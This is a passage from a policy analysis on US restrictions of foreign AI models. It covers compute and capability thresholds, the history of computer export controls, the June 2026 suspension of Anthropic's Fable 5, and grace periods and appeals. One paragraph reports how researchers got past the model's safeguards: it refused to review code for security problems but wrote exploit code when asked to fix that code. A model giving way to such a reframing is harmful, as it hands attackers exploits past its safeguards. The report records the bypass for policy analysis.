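Composer 2 might be hard to identify with any of these methods because Cursor trained it so heavily, so failing to find a match would prove very little. But its weights may have changed less than the compute figure suggests, since reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts at tasks. If a regulator did find a match, it would have good reason to demand Cursor's training records, which should show directly which weights the company started from.

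### Whether released weights make restriction pointless

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that once the weights of a dangerous model are public, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The files are easy to copy, and nobody has a reliable way to verify that every copy is gone. Barnett is writing about models that could cause a catastrophe, or help someone build a model that could, and concludes that governments should prevent them from being trained.

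Thomas thinks a rule can still be worthwhile because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. He gives no figure, and the OpenRouter and Ramp data aren't enough to calculate one. The best-known cases fit his claim. Airbnb runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, and Cursor used Fireworks even though it has the engineers to run its own servers. A few prominent companies aren't enough to establish how the average business behaves, but a rule on hosts would reach some important users.

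How much the leaks matter depends on what the restriction is for. If the goal is to keep American companies from using email agents that are easy to hijack, a rule on hosts and software vendors could prevent much of the harm, even with thousands of copies of K3 in circulation. Most companies have lawyers and customers, and wouldn't risk a large fine to save money on a model.

Barnett's argument is much more convincing if the government is worried about attackers. In October 2026, CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. At most, a rule on American hosts would make such hackers buy their own hardware or find a host abroad.

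Restrictions could become easier to enforce if Chinese developers publish fewer weights. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, after Beijing proposed controls on AI exports. If a model is available only through Alibaba's servers, there are no downloaded copies to find, and blocking Alibaba's service would stop most American use. But such a model would also be harder for CAISI to test.

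## How often the threshold must be revised

As AI models improve, more and more ordinary ones exceed a fixed threshold, including many that nobody meant to restrict. Developers also learn to reach a dangerous ability with less compute, so a threshold based on training compute starts to miss the models it was written to cover.

### Ordinary models above the line

The most detailed forecast of how many models a fixed threshold would cover is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). If past trends continue, about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Depending on how fast investment grows, the number could be anywhere from 10 to 80 in 2027 and from 61 to 528 in 2030. The forecast counts a base model and everything developers later train from it as one model, so a rule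 that counted derivatives separately would cover many more.

The low end now looks more likely for 2027, because Thomas counted only a handful in July 2026 and most of Anthropic's models that year were below the threshold.

Newer models overtake test-score thresholds in the same way. In June 2026, a threshold of 170 on Anthropic's version of the capability index would have been just above Fable 5's score. Fable 5.2 now scores 179.4, and foreign models a few months behind will pass 170 too. If the government chose 170 because a model with that score is dangerous, the rule should cover every model that reaches it. If it chose 170 only to describe the best models of mid-2026, the threshold is out of date.

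### Dangerous ability below the line

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of general capability falls about sixfold a year. They studied three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same methods, to see how much extra compute raises a capability score. They then measured how much the best models improved each year beyond what their extra compute could explain. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 to the score, and better methods add 0.297 a year, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

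If an ability takes C operations today and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, it will take C/g^t operations after t years. With g = 6, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. The requirement falls below 10^25 after ln 10 / ln 6 years, or about 15 months.

| Yearly saving | What took 10^26 takes, a year later | Months until it takes half as much | Months until it takes 10^25 |
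|---|---|---|---|
| **3-fold** | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7.6 | 25 |
| **6-fold** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 | 15 |
| **9-fold** | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 13 |
| **50-fold** | 2 × 10^24 | 2.1 | 7 |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. An earlier estimate was threefold, and Ho and colleagues' full range runs from 1 (no saving) to 50. They get about ninefold when they look at the models that used compute most efficiently instead of the most capable ones. The ninefold figure may better reflect the savings of a developer trying to stay under a threshold, who would pick the most efficient methods available.

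The calculation also assumes that:

- the saving is the same for small and large training runs,
- dangerous abilities get cheaper at the same rate as general ability,
- foreign developers learn the better methods as soon as anyone else does, and
- nobody uses distillation, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out.

The last two assumptions probably err in opposite directions. A threshold would last longer if methods spread slowly, but distillation would shorten its life.

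Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold saving in compute, this would cut the cost of reaching a given ability almost eightfold a year. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $13 million next year, which many more companies could afford.

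The two problems require opposite changes to a compute threshold. Epoch AI assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a government that wanted to keep covering only models near the largest size would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 to about 2.1 × 10^27 after two years. If it wanted to keep covering models of the same ability, it would have to lower the threshold to about 2.8 × 10^24. A single threshold can't do both, so the law has to state which purpose it serves.

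A test of a specific dangerous ability avoids this conflict because it measures the ability directly, although testers would still have to replace its tasks from time to time.

### American computer export thresholds, 1992 to 2006

The United States has already tried to keep a technical threshold up to date in a fast-moving industry. In the 1990s, it required licences to export computers above a certain speed, because such computers could help other countries design nuclear weapons and missiles. The Commerce Department measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

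McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace most of the changes in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report. From 1996, the threshold depended on the destination, so the later figures below are for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| **1992** | 195 |
| **1994** | 1,500 |
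| **January 1996** | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| **July 1999** | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones (from January 2000) |
| **February 2000** | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| **August 2000** | 28,000 for all buyers |
| **January 2001** | 85,000 |
| **January 2002** | 190,000 (from March) |

The threshold for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in about six years.

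#### The six-month wait and the Apple G4

In 1997, American companies shipped fast computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and Chinese military users without licences. Congress responded with a second threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, above which exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer to the China group. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. To raise the threshold, the president had to send Congress a written justification and then wait six months.

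President Clinton proposed raising the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999, but the change could not take effect until January 2000. In between, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. *Prepared Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (1999), testimony on behalf of the computer industry, put one version at 2,775 MTOPS. IBM was selling a personal computer that reached 2,130 MTOPS.

A civilian customer in China could still buy a Power Mac G4 if the seller gave notice and no agency objected. *Export Controls* (1999), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), sets out the rules. The licensing level for civilian buyers had already risen to 12,300 in July, and only the increases in the notification level and the military level had yet to take effect. The restriction was therefore milder than the ban on sales described in Tom's Hardware's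 *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

Giving notice was still a serious obstacle for mass-market products. Exporters had to identify the final customer, but computer companies often sold through chains of distributors and didn't know who that was. At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999), Hoydysh said some companies had lost sales, or had removed features to get a computer below the threshold. He added in his written testimony that the industry's product cycles typically ran about three months, half as long as the wait. He wanted Congress to take 30 days, as it did for sales of tanks and combat aircraft.

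Gary Milhollin, who ran a group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, told the same hearing that the system was working. Exporters only had to fill in a form and wait ten days, and the government was getting three or four notices a day. GAO's figures partly support him. Of 938 proposed exports between February 1998 and March 1999, agencies allowed 828 without a licence and required applications for 101. They approved 16 of those applications, denied six and returned the rest, which in effect blocked those sales.

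This suggests that an old threshold can still be useful if crossing it leads only to a quick check. It would do much more harm if crossing it kept a product off the market. Milhollin also pointed out that in 1995 the industry had expected 7,000-MTOPS computers to be widely available by 1997, and that this still hadn't happened. A government that revises a threshold based on forecasts may therefore loosen it too early.

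A proposal to shorten the six-month wait was pending by May 2000, according to *Senate Hearing 106-596*. That October, Congress cut a notice period in the export rules to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it as the notice for moving a country to a different group, but the 2002 increase in the threshold also took effect about two months after its announcement. Because of the earlier delays, the notification level was not due to reach 28,000 until February 2001, a month after the president had raised the licensing level to 85,000.

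#### What the auditors criticised

GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) concluded that the whole system was ineffective. The government controlled individual machines, but buyers could link many uncontrolled ones into a cluster. Clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the threshold was 28,000. MTOPS was also an outdated measure because it depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and left out other factors, such as how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory.

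GAO also criticised how officials justified each increase. The law required the president to consider every militarily significant use of the newly released computers and the effect on national security. The August 2000 justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses and did not assess the effect of any of them. Officials had chosen 28,000 because they expected computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000, to be common by early 2001. In August 2002, GAO's *Export Controls* found that the justification for the increase to 190,000 also did not fully meet the law's requirements.

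In practice, officials considered which computers they could still control, not which were safe to release. That may have been the only realistic approach, since an unenforceable threshold offers no protection. But a government that always follows the market will eventually release everything. To keep this from happening by accident, an AI rule could require officials to publish a separate finding on what people could do with the models they were about to stop restricting.

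#### Replacing the measure

Replacing the measure took much longer than changing the threshold. A study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, did not approve a replacement until December 2005. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts the high-precision additions and multiplications a computer can do each second, weighted by the type of processor. The United States adopted it in 2006.

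Several AI proposals, including Thomas's, would start with training compute and later switch to a capability test. The history of MTOPS suggests that the law should set a deadline for the switch. Without one, compute could remain the measure long after it is widely considered a bad one.

### Five ways to schedule revisions

Hassabis proposes updating the threshold on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter at first. The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act*, a U.S. House discussion draft from April 2026, would use an annual assessment to set limits on AI hardware exports. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. A law could also tie the threshold to the frontier automatically, or make it expire unless renewed.

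| Method | Who decides | How fast | Retesting of admitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed calendar** | The standards body | Every three months at first | Hassabis doesn't specify |
| **Annual assessment** | The Commerce Secretary, working with the Director of National Intelligence | Once a year | Not applicable to chips, but a laboratory would check each licensed shipment |
| **Delegated act** | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Usually at least three months after adoption | None required, but a lower threshold could bring in older models |
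| **Automatic indexing** | Nobody, once the law sets the formula | Within days of a new frontier model's test | Only if the test changes |
| **Expiry unless renewed** | Congress, or an official it names | On a fixed date | Only if the renewal requires it |

#### A fixed calendar

How often to revise a compute threshold depends on how much error a government will accept. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a sixth each year, it drops by about 36% between quarterly revisions and 83% between annual ones. To keep the threshold within a factor of two of the compute needed, a government would have to revise it every four or five months.

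Quarterly revision would keep up with advances in AI capabilities, but it would make planning difficult because a threshold could change several times while a developer was building a single model. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a year's thresholds in advance and changing them at quarterly reviews only if new evidence justified it.

#### An annual assessment

The House draft, which would apply to exports to China and several other countries, has the most detailed procedure. Officials would first publish metrics for AI hardware, such as processing power and memory bandwidth. Each year they would identify the best chip that Chinese companies mass-produce in China. A chip would count only if its makers could meet at least a quarter of the restricted countries' demand for AI hardware. American companies could not export anything more than 10% better than that chip. If no Chinese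 chip qualified, the government would refuse all export applications.

Officials couldn't lower the limit from one year to the next unless they identified a specific security threat. After two years they could change the measures with 90 days' notice to Congress, but either of two congressional committees could block them from removing or altering a measure. That veto may well be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule the executive without passing a law.

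A rule on foreign models could borrow the central idea by exempting any foreign model that is only slightly better than the models Americans can already download from unrestricted developers, since restricting it would take little away from an attacker. The rule would need to set the margin in points on a named version of a capability index. A percentage margin, such as 10%, works for processing power but not for a capability index, which has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set the zero of their index at the difficulty of one particular benchmark, and a different choice would have fitted the data equally well.

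The ban on lowering the threshold would also be a mistake in a rule based on training compute. As methods improve, the same dangerous ability takes less compute to reach, so a government has to lower the threshold to keep covering it.

#### Delegated acts

The Commission must amend its threshold when technical progress requires it, but has no fixed date for doing so. Once it adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. That is fast for legislation, but if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it would fall by more than half in those six months.

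The main weakness is that the Commission can leave the threshold unchanged. Requiring it to publish a review every six months, even if the review concluded that no change was needed, would make delay more visible.

#### Automatic indexing

An indexed clause might read:

> This part applies to any foreign AI model that scores above a line five points below the score of the best publicly available American model. The Center shall recalculate the line within seven days of each American release.

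If the threshold were based only on Anthropic's models, it would have been 164.9 after the release of Fable 5 and would be 174.4 with Fable 5.2. A foreign model that scored 170 would have been restricted at first and would now be unrestricted, although its abilities hadn't changed. That is reasonable if the purpose is to give American defenders a head start, but it makes little sense if the model is dangerous in itself, because it would become legal once an American company built a better one.

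Indexing removes officials' discretion, including their opportunity to favour particular companies. But it makes the choice of test much more important, since any error in the American model's score would immediately move the threshold for every foreign developer.

#### Expiry unless renewed

An expiry clause puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the threshold:

> The threshold expires 12 months after it takes effect unless the Secretary publishes new test results and a finding that models above it still pose a serious risk.

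The requirement for new results would address GAO's complaint about unsupported justifications. But a restriction might lapse because officials were busy or disagreed about something else, and a dangerous model would then be legal until they acted.

An expiry date doesn't always end a restriction, however. The Export Administration Act, the main law behind the computer thresholds, expired in August 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress replaced the law in 2018. If Congress wants an AI threshold to end on its expiry date, it should forbid the president to continue the same restriction under another law.

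### Retesting models already admitted

When officials change only a threshold's value, they can often reclassify models already admitted by using existing records. Suppose a government lowers a compute threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 operations. A model whose records show it was trained with 7 × 10^25 operations is now covered. Officials can reuse existing test scores in the same way if the test hasn't changed.

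A new test is harder to handle because its scores aren't on the same scale as the old ones. Ho and colleagues' method offers a partial solution. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to put 38 benchmarks on one scale, linking the benchmarks through models that had been tested on several of them. In the same way, a regulator could run its new test on some of the admitted models and estimate how the others would score.

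These estimates would be less reliable for a narrow skill. Anthropic's models scored higher on a coding benchmark than Ho and colleagues' method predicted, and lower on a benchmark that used images. The regulator should directly test any model whose estimated result is close to the threshold.

The software around a model can also improve after officials admit the model. If there is evidence that this has made the model more dangerous, a rule should allow officials to test it again, even though its weights and the threshold have not changed.

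Retesting every admitted model would quickly overwhelm a small office. Testing 30 models every quarter would mean 120 evaluations a year, not counting new models. The computer export rules created a similar problem because Congress required officials to inspect many exported machines in person. By January 2002, they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, according to testimony that McLoughlin and Fergusson cite. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to fall under the controls.

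A more selective clause could read:

> When the Center changes a test or threshold, it shall retest every admitted model that companies still offer and whose recorded or estimated result is close to the new threshold. It may retest any other admitted model if there is evidence of a new dangerous use. Companies may continue to offer a model until the Center publishes the new result.

This would leave out models that businesses have stopped offering, which should greatly reduce the amount of retesting because developers replace their models so quickly. It would also keep models available while they waited for the Center to retest them. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the law could instead suspend new hosting until the retest was complete.

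## What happens when the rules change at short notice

A schedule for revising thresholds lets companies plan, but officials may also want to act immediately on new information. In June 2026, the US government forced an American developer to withdraw two models within hours. It used an export control, so the episode isn't a legal precedent for restricting imports, but it is the best evidence so far of what happens to customers when a government bars a model at short notice.

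### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners doing defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21pm in Washington, Anthropic received an unpublished letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He required a licence before any foreign nationals could use either model, including those working in Anthropic's offices. The order applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

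Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the concern. Six days after the order, Duncan (2026) reported that the government had still given no official explanation.

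A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. According to Forrester's *Total Recall*, the model refused to review some code for security problems but complied when asked to fix the code. It identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order didn't keep this particular ability from anyone. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and officials could reasonably have feared that a bypass with minor results would lead to a worse one.

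Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said other departments hadn't formally reviewed the order, because a private letter of this kind doesn't require that review.

The models came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. DW notes that the Commerce Department can reimpose the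 restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often, which makes the product slightly less useful to customers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a restricted launch on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says an unnamed developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* identifies the developer as OpenAI and says the government approved the partners. There is no public sign of a licence order like Anthropic's, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best products and would have found the request hard to refuse.

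### The effects on customers and allied governments

The suspension probably did little direct damage. Forrester thinks it probably didn't affect large companies much, because the models were only three days old and few of them had built anything important on the models. A suspension six months later could have done much more damage.

Some customers objected. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had lost access, but it gives no example of a hospital that had to stop or change its work. Axios reports that the loss of Mythos 5 weakened allies' cyber capabilities, but it also gives no details.

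The political effects are better documented. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Birchall (2026), in *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, found that a decision made without warning or appeal had unsettled European businesses. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied governments negotiate guarantees of access to gain some protection against another sudden order.

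Competitors used the alarm to promote their own models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as a model without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats these launches as responses to the order. But Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, which could have affected at most the timing of the release and the advertising.

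### What carries over to imports

The legal powers Lutnick used mostly don't apply to imports. He relied on export law, and even there his authority was doubtful, because the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order behind the ICTS programme was written with imports in mind. Under that programme, the department normally gives a company a preliminary decision and 30 days to respond before it bans anything. A president could act faster by declaring an emergency, but the exemption for informational materials would still apply.

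An import rule would also be easier to apply in one respect, because it would cover everyone in the United States and American hosts wouldn't have to sort their customers by nationality.

The most important difference is that Fable 5 ran only on servers belonging to Anthropic and its cloud partners, so every customer lost it at once. An American company with its own copy of Kimi K3 would still have a working model after a ban, but would have to stop using it to obey the law. The government could therefore give such companies time to stop using the model, and would not need Moonshot's cooperation to do so. Customers of Moonshot's hosted service would be in much the same position as Anthropic's customers were, because Moonshot or the American government could cut them off immediately.

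### China's export list and the American chip rule

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed 40 additions, most of them concerning AI, to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Companies had a month to comment on the draft, but from the day it was published they had to register any export of the listed technologies, including exports they had already begun. ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the list with such an interim registration system.

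The draft covers the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 operations of training compute, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on one of several measures. K3 is over the parameter threshold, but its weights are exempt because they are already public. Its successor's weights might not be exempt. According to ChinaTalk, the exemption gives developers a reason to release new models before the rule is final. It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as exporting them. An American business that builds on Kimi could therefore lose access to future versions because of a decision in Beijing, even if Washington never restricts them.

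The November chip rule took effect before anyone could comment on it. The department is taking comments for 60 days after publication, until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already served the companies covered by the rule have 90 days to get a licence, and some shipments already on their way have 30 days. The department also made claims, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable, about whether earlier arrangements were legal, so the 90 days may not protect an operator from questions about its past conduct. Chips already installed abroad may also need a new authorisation later if the operator starts using them for different customers (National Law Review, 2026).

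| Change | Time before it applied | Activity already under way | Published text | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **June letter to Anthropic** | About 90 minutes | Had to stop | No | None |
| **China's draft list** | None for registration; licences come later | Must register | Yes | One month, before the final list |
| **US chip rule** | Three days from release | 90 days to get a licence | Yes | 60 days, after it took effect |

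The chip rule shows that a government can act quickly and still treat existing operators differently from new ones. Lutnick could have barred new customers from Fable 5 first, though that wouldn't have helped if a foreign intelligence service already had an account.

### Replacing a barred model

A business must first find every place where it uses the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recommends checking for alternative names for the model and for fallback settings, which may send requests to it automatically when another model fails. Forrester adds that a company needs to know which models its software suppliers use and whether those suppliers have tested a replacement.

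Finding a substitute involves more than picking one with a similar benchmark score. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month:

1. Staff limited the candidates to models that met the company's rules on privacy, licensing, cost and location.
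2. They dropped two that couldn't reliably produce answers in the required format.
3. They compared the others with the old model on correctness, speed and how often each declined to answer. People graded a sample of the answers, which let the team estimate how often its automatic grader was wrong.
4. They checked the tone of the answers and chose a model for each region.

Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the main replacement. Its accuracy on the company's own questions was about 10 percentage points higher than the old model's, though the test was small and the real gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. None of the other finalists was available in two of the regions outside the United States. If a new rule barred American companies from using Qwen anywhere, Verint would have to repeat the whole evaluation and consider more models.

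*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its instructions to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a set procedure. Even a couple of weeks is far longer than Anthropic's customers had.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured the work involved in thousands of public software projects after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google shut down a model. The typical changes were:

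| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions to a model only** | 2 | 6 |
| **Agents and tools** | 5 | 63 |
| **Searching documents** | 7 | 155 |
| **Retrained model** | 14 | 693 |

The last row comes from only 62 cases. In a smaller sample checked by hand, the three more complicated types were closer together. Counting lines of code also misses most of the testing.

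A derivative model is the hardest to replace because its training applies to one set of weights. A company can keep its training data, but has to repeat the training on a new base model and test the result. If a rule barred everything built on Kimi K2.5, Cursor would have to redo the expensive training that turned it into Composer 2. A small company might not be able to afford that. It would also need to know whether the rule covered its model, which depends on how derivatives are defined and traced.

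Contracts with AI providers are unlikely to help much. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) notes that most agreements let an AI provider suspend its service to comply with regulation. A business that loses a model this way may have no claim against the provider but still owe its own customers a working product. It can reduce the risk by reserving a similar right in its customer contracts, along with the right to substitute another model.

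### What short notice costs

Kim's study also has the best evidence on how much notice businesses need. An estimated 82% of the projects that moved away from a closed model did so after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, whose users got 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13% for an OpenAI service whose users got a year's notice. Kim estimates that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late move by about 60%.

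Factors other than notice clearly matter too, since the late share ranged from 59% to 97% among OpenAI shutdowns with about six months' notice. The service with a year's notice also required developers to rewrite their code, which may have made them plan ahead. Moving late didn't always mean something had broken. Reviewers classed about 40% of the late changes they checked as repairs to a working product.

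A ban could be more disruptive than these shutdowns. Of the projects that named a replacement, only 8% switched to another company. Most stayed with the same provider, usually moving to the successor it recommended. If the government barred Moonshot altogether, the successor to K3 would be illegal too. Kim's sample includes many small projects, though, and a business with lawyers and paying customers would probably react faster than a hobbyist.

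Research on trade suggests that the threat of a restriction can reduce trade and investment even if the government never imposes it. Until 2001, Congress could have ended China's normal tariff treatment in any year, but it never did. Ending it would have raised the average American tariff on Chinese goods from about 4% to 31%. The economists Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimated in 2017 that removing this threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. Exporters had been reluctant to make investments that a single vote could ruin. In 2020, Dario Caldara and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimated that greater uncertainty about trade policy reduced American business investment in 2018 by roughly 1 to 2%.

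These figures concern tariffs on goods, and replacing a model is usually much cheaper than moving a factory. The effect is probably smaller for an AI company that only sends instructions to K3, and larger for one that has spent millions retraining it. The clearest figure for a suddenly restricted product comes from chips. In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia by private letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. National Law Review notes that the government reversed its position three months later. Longer notice would have let Nvidia sell more of its stock, but it would also have let Chinese companies buy more chips before the restriction began.

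### Notice requirements and their exceptions

American agencies usually must publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. For rules with a large economic effect, the delay is normally 60 days. An agency can skip these steps if it has "good cause", for example because a delay would be dangerous, or if the rule concerns military or foreign affairs.

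Export rules are almost entirely exempt from the usual rulemaking procedures, which is why the chip rule could take effect immediately. The connected-vehicle rule restricts imports, and the department proposed it publicly in September 2024 and took comments before finalising it. A future import rule might skip those steps. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, services, data and technology across the border are foreign affairs, which are also exempt. If courts accepted his declaration, a rule on foreign models could take effect with no notice, but they may well decide for themselves whether such a rule counts as foreign affairs.

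World Trade Organization rules have a similar structure. If a capability test counts as a technical regulation, the United States would have to notify other members and let them comment, in addition to the usual six-month wait. In the clove cigarette case, the United States also lost on the wait, because it had allowed only three months between passing the ban and enforcing it. A country can skip the wait for an urgent problem of safety, health or national security, but must then notify the other members immediately, explain the problem and consider their comments. For services, a country has to publish its measures by the time they take effect, except in an emergency. A secret import order like the June letter would be hard to defend under either set of rules unless the emergency was real.

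### When speed is worth the cost

Testers can discover a dangerous ability at any time, including after an official review. According to Dawn's source close to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before the Amazon report. If someone found a reliable way to make a model design a new pathogen, a 60-day comment period would be far too long. Advance notice can also defeat a restriction, because people who expect it will download the weights before it takes effect.

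Speed matters most when a single company controls the model. If Anthropic switches off a dangerous version of Fable 5, attackers lose access too. Moonshot could have done the same with K3 during the 11 days in July when it offered the model only as a hosted service, but an American order could have stopped only people who couldn't get around a block. Once the weights are public, an overnight ban mostly disrupts law-abiding companies. A government that wants to restrict a published model because it is easy to hijack or because its developer answers to the Chinese government can usually wait a few weeks, unless it learns of an attack in progress.

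### Emergency orders that expire

A law can allow immediate action and limit how long it lasts without proof:

> The Secretary may order companies to stop offering a model for up to 14 days if there is credible evidence that it gives users a serious new ability to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The order then ends unless the Center's tests confirm that ability.

American law already allows temporary restrictions. A federal judge can forbid something without hearing the other side, but normally for no more than 14 days, which can be extended once. The Commerce Department can suspend a company's export privileges for up to 180 days at a time. It can also put a newly important technology in a temporary export category whose entries normally lapse after a year unless officials extend them. Mayer Brown suggests using this category for AI models, since every developer could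 see from a published entry which capabilities concern the government.

Fourteen days is probably enough for a cyber test as narrow as the first one run on K3. A biology trial with human volunteers would take longer, so the law might let a judge extend the order once. It should also forbid a second order based on the same evidence, so that officials can't use repeated orders to keep a model off the market indefinitely.

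### Grace periods and existing users

The time people get to stop using a model should depend on the danger and on how hard the model is to replace. Suppose testers find that a Chinese open-weight model is easy to hijack through email. A rule could treat its uses differently:

| Use | New users | Existing users |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents that read email or websites** | Barred at once | 14 days |
| **Translation and other text tasks** | Barred after 90 days | 90 days |
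| **Products built on a retrained version, with no access to outside messages** | Barred at once | One year |
| **Research on an isolated computer** | Allowed | Allowed |

The periods are guesses, but Kim's results suggest that 90 days would still leave many businesses rushing to comply. A company should be allowed to block outside messages instead of replacing the model if that would make its email agent safe to keep running. These distinctions would make little sense for a model that helps attackers break into networks, and hosts would have to cut off suspicious customers immediately, whatever they claimed to be doing.

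The rule should define existing users as those who had the model before the announcement, as the chip rule does for data centres. Otherwise companies would rush to adopt the model during the grace period. Protection should cover only the version existing users already have, since a new version might have different abilities. The drawback is that early adopters would keep a cheap model that their competitors couldn't get.

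Businesses also have to believe the deadline will hold. Google postponed the shutdown of its Gemini 2.0 Flash model from March to June 2026, and Kim found no rush to replace it before either date. Kim can't tell whether the postponement caused this, but businesses that expect another extension have little reason to prepare. American companies may have learned to expect extensions from the repeated pauses in enforcing the TikTok law.

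### Published reasons and quick appeal

Officials may need to keep the details of an exploit secret, but they can usually name the ability that worries them and the test that found it. Competing developers could then check their own models for the same problem, and customers could estimate how long the restriction would last. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that an American company with Chinese owners was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond before the president made it give up its property. A host that had to stop offering K3 could make a similar argument, although a court might accept a later hearing in a real emergency.

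Export law largely excludes the usual form of judicial review, which makes lawsuits like Legion's harder to win. A law on foreign models could instead let any affected host or customer appeal to a judge, who would have to rule within ten days and could examine classified evidence in private. Letting only the developer appeal would be of little use, because a developer such as Moonshot might never appear in an American court. The restriction could stay in force during those ten days, with the government bearing the burden of proof.
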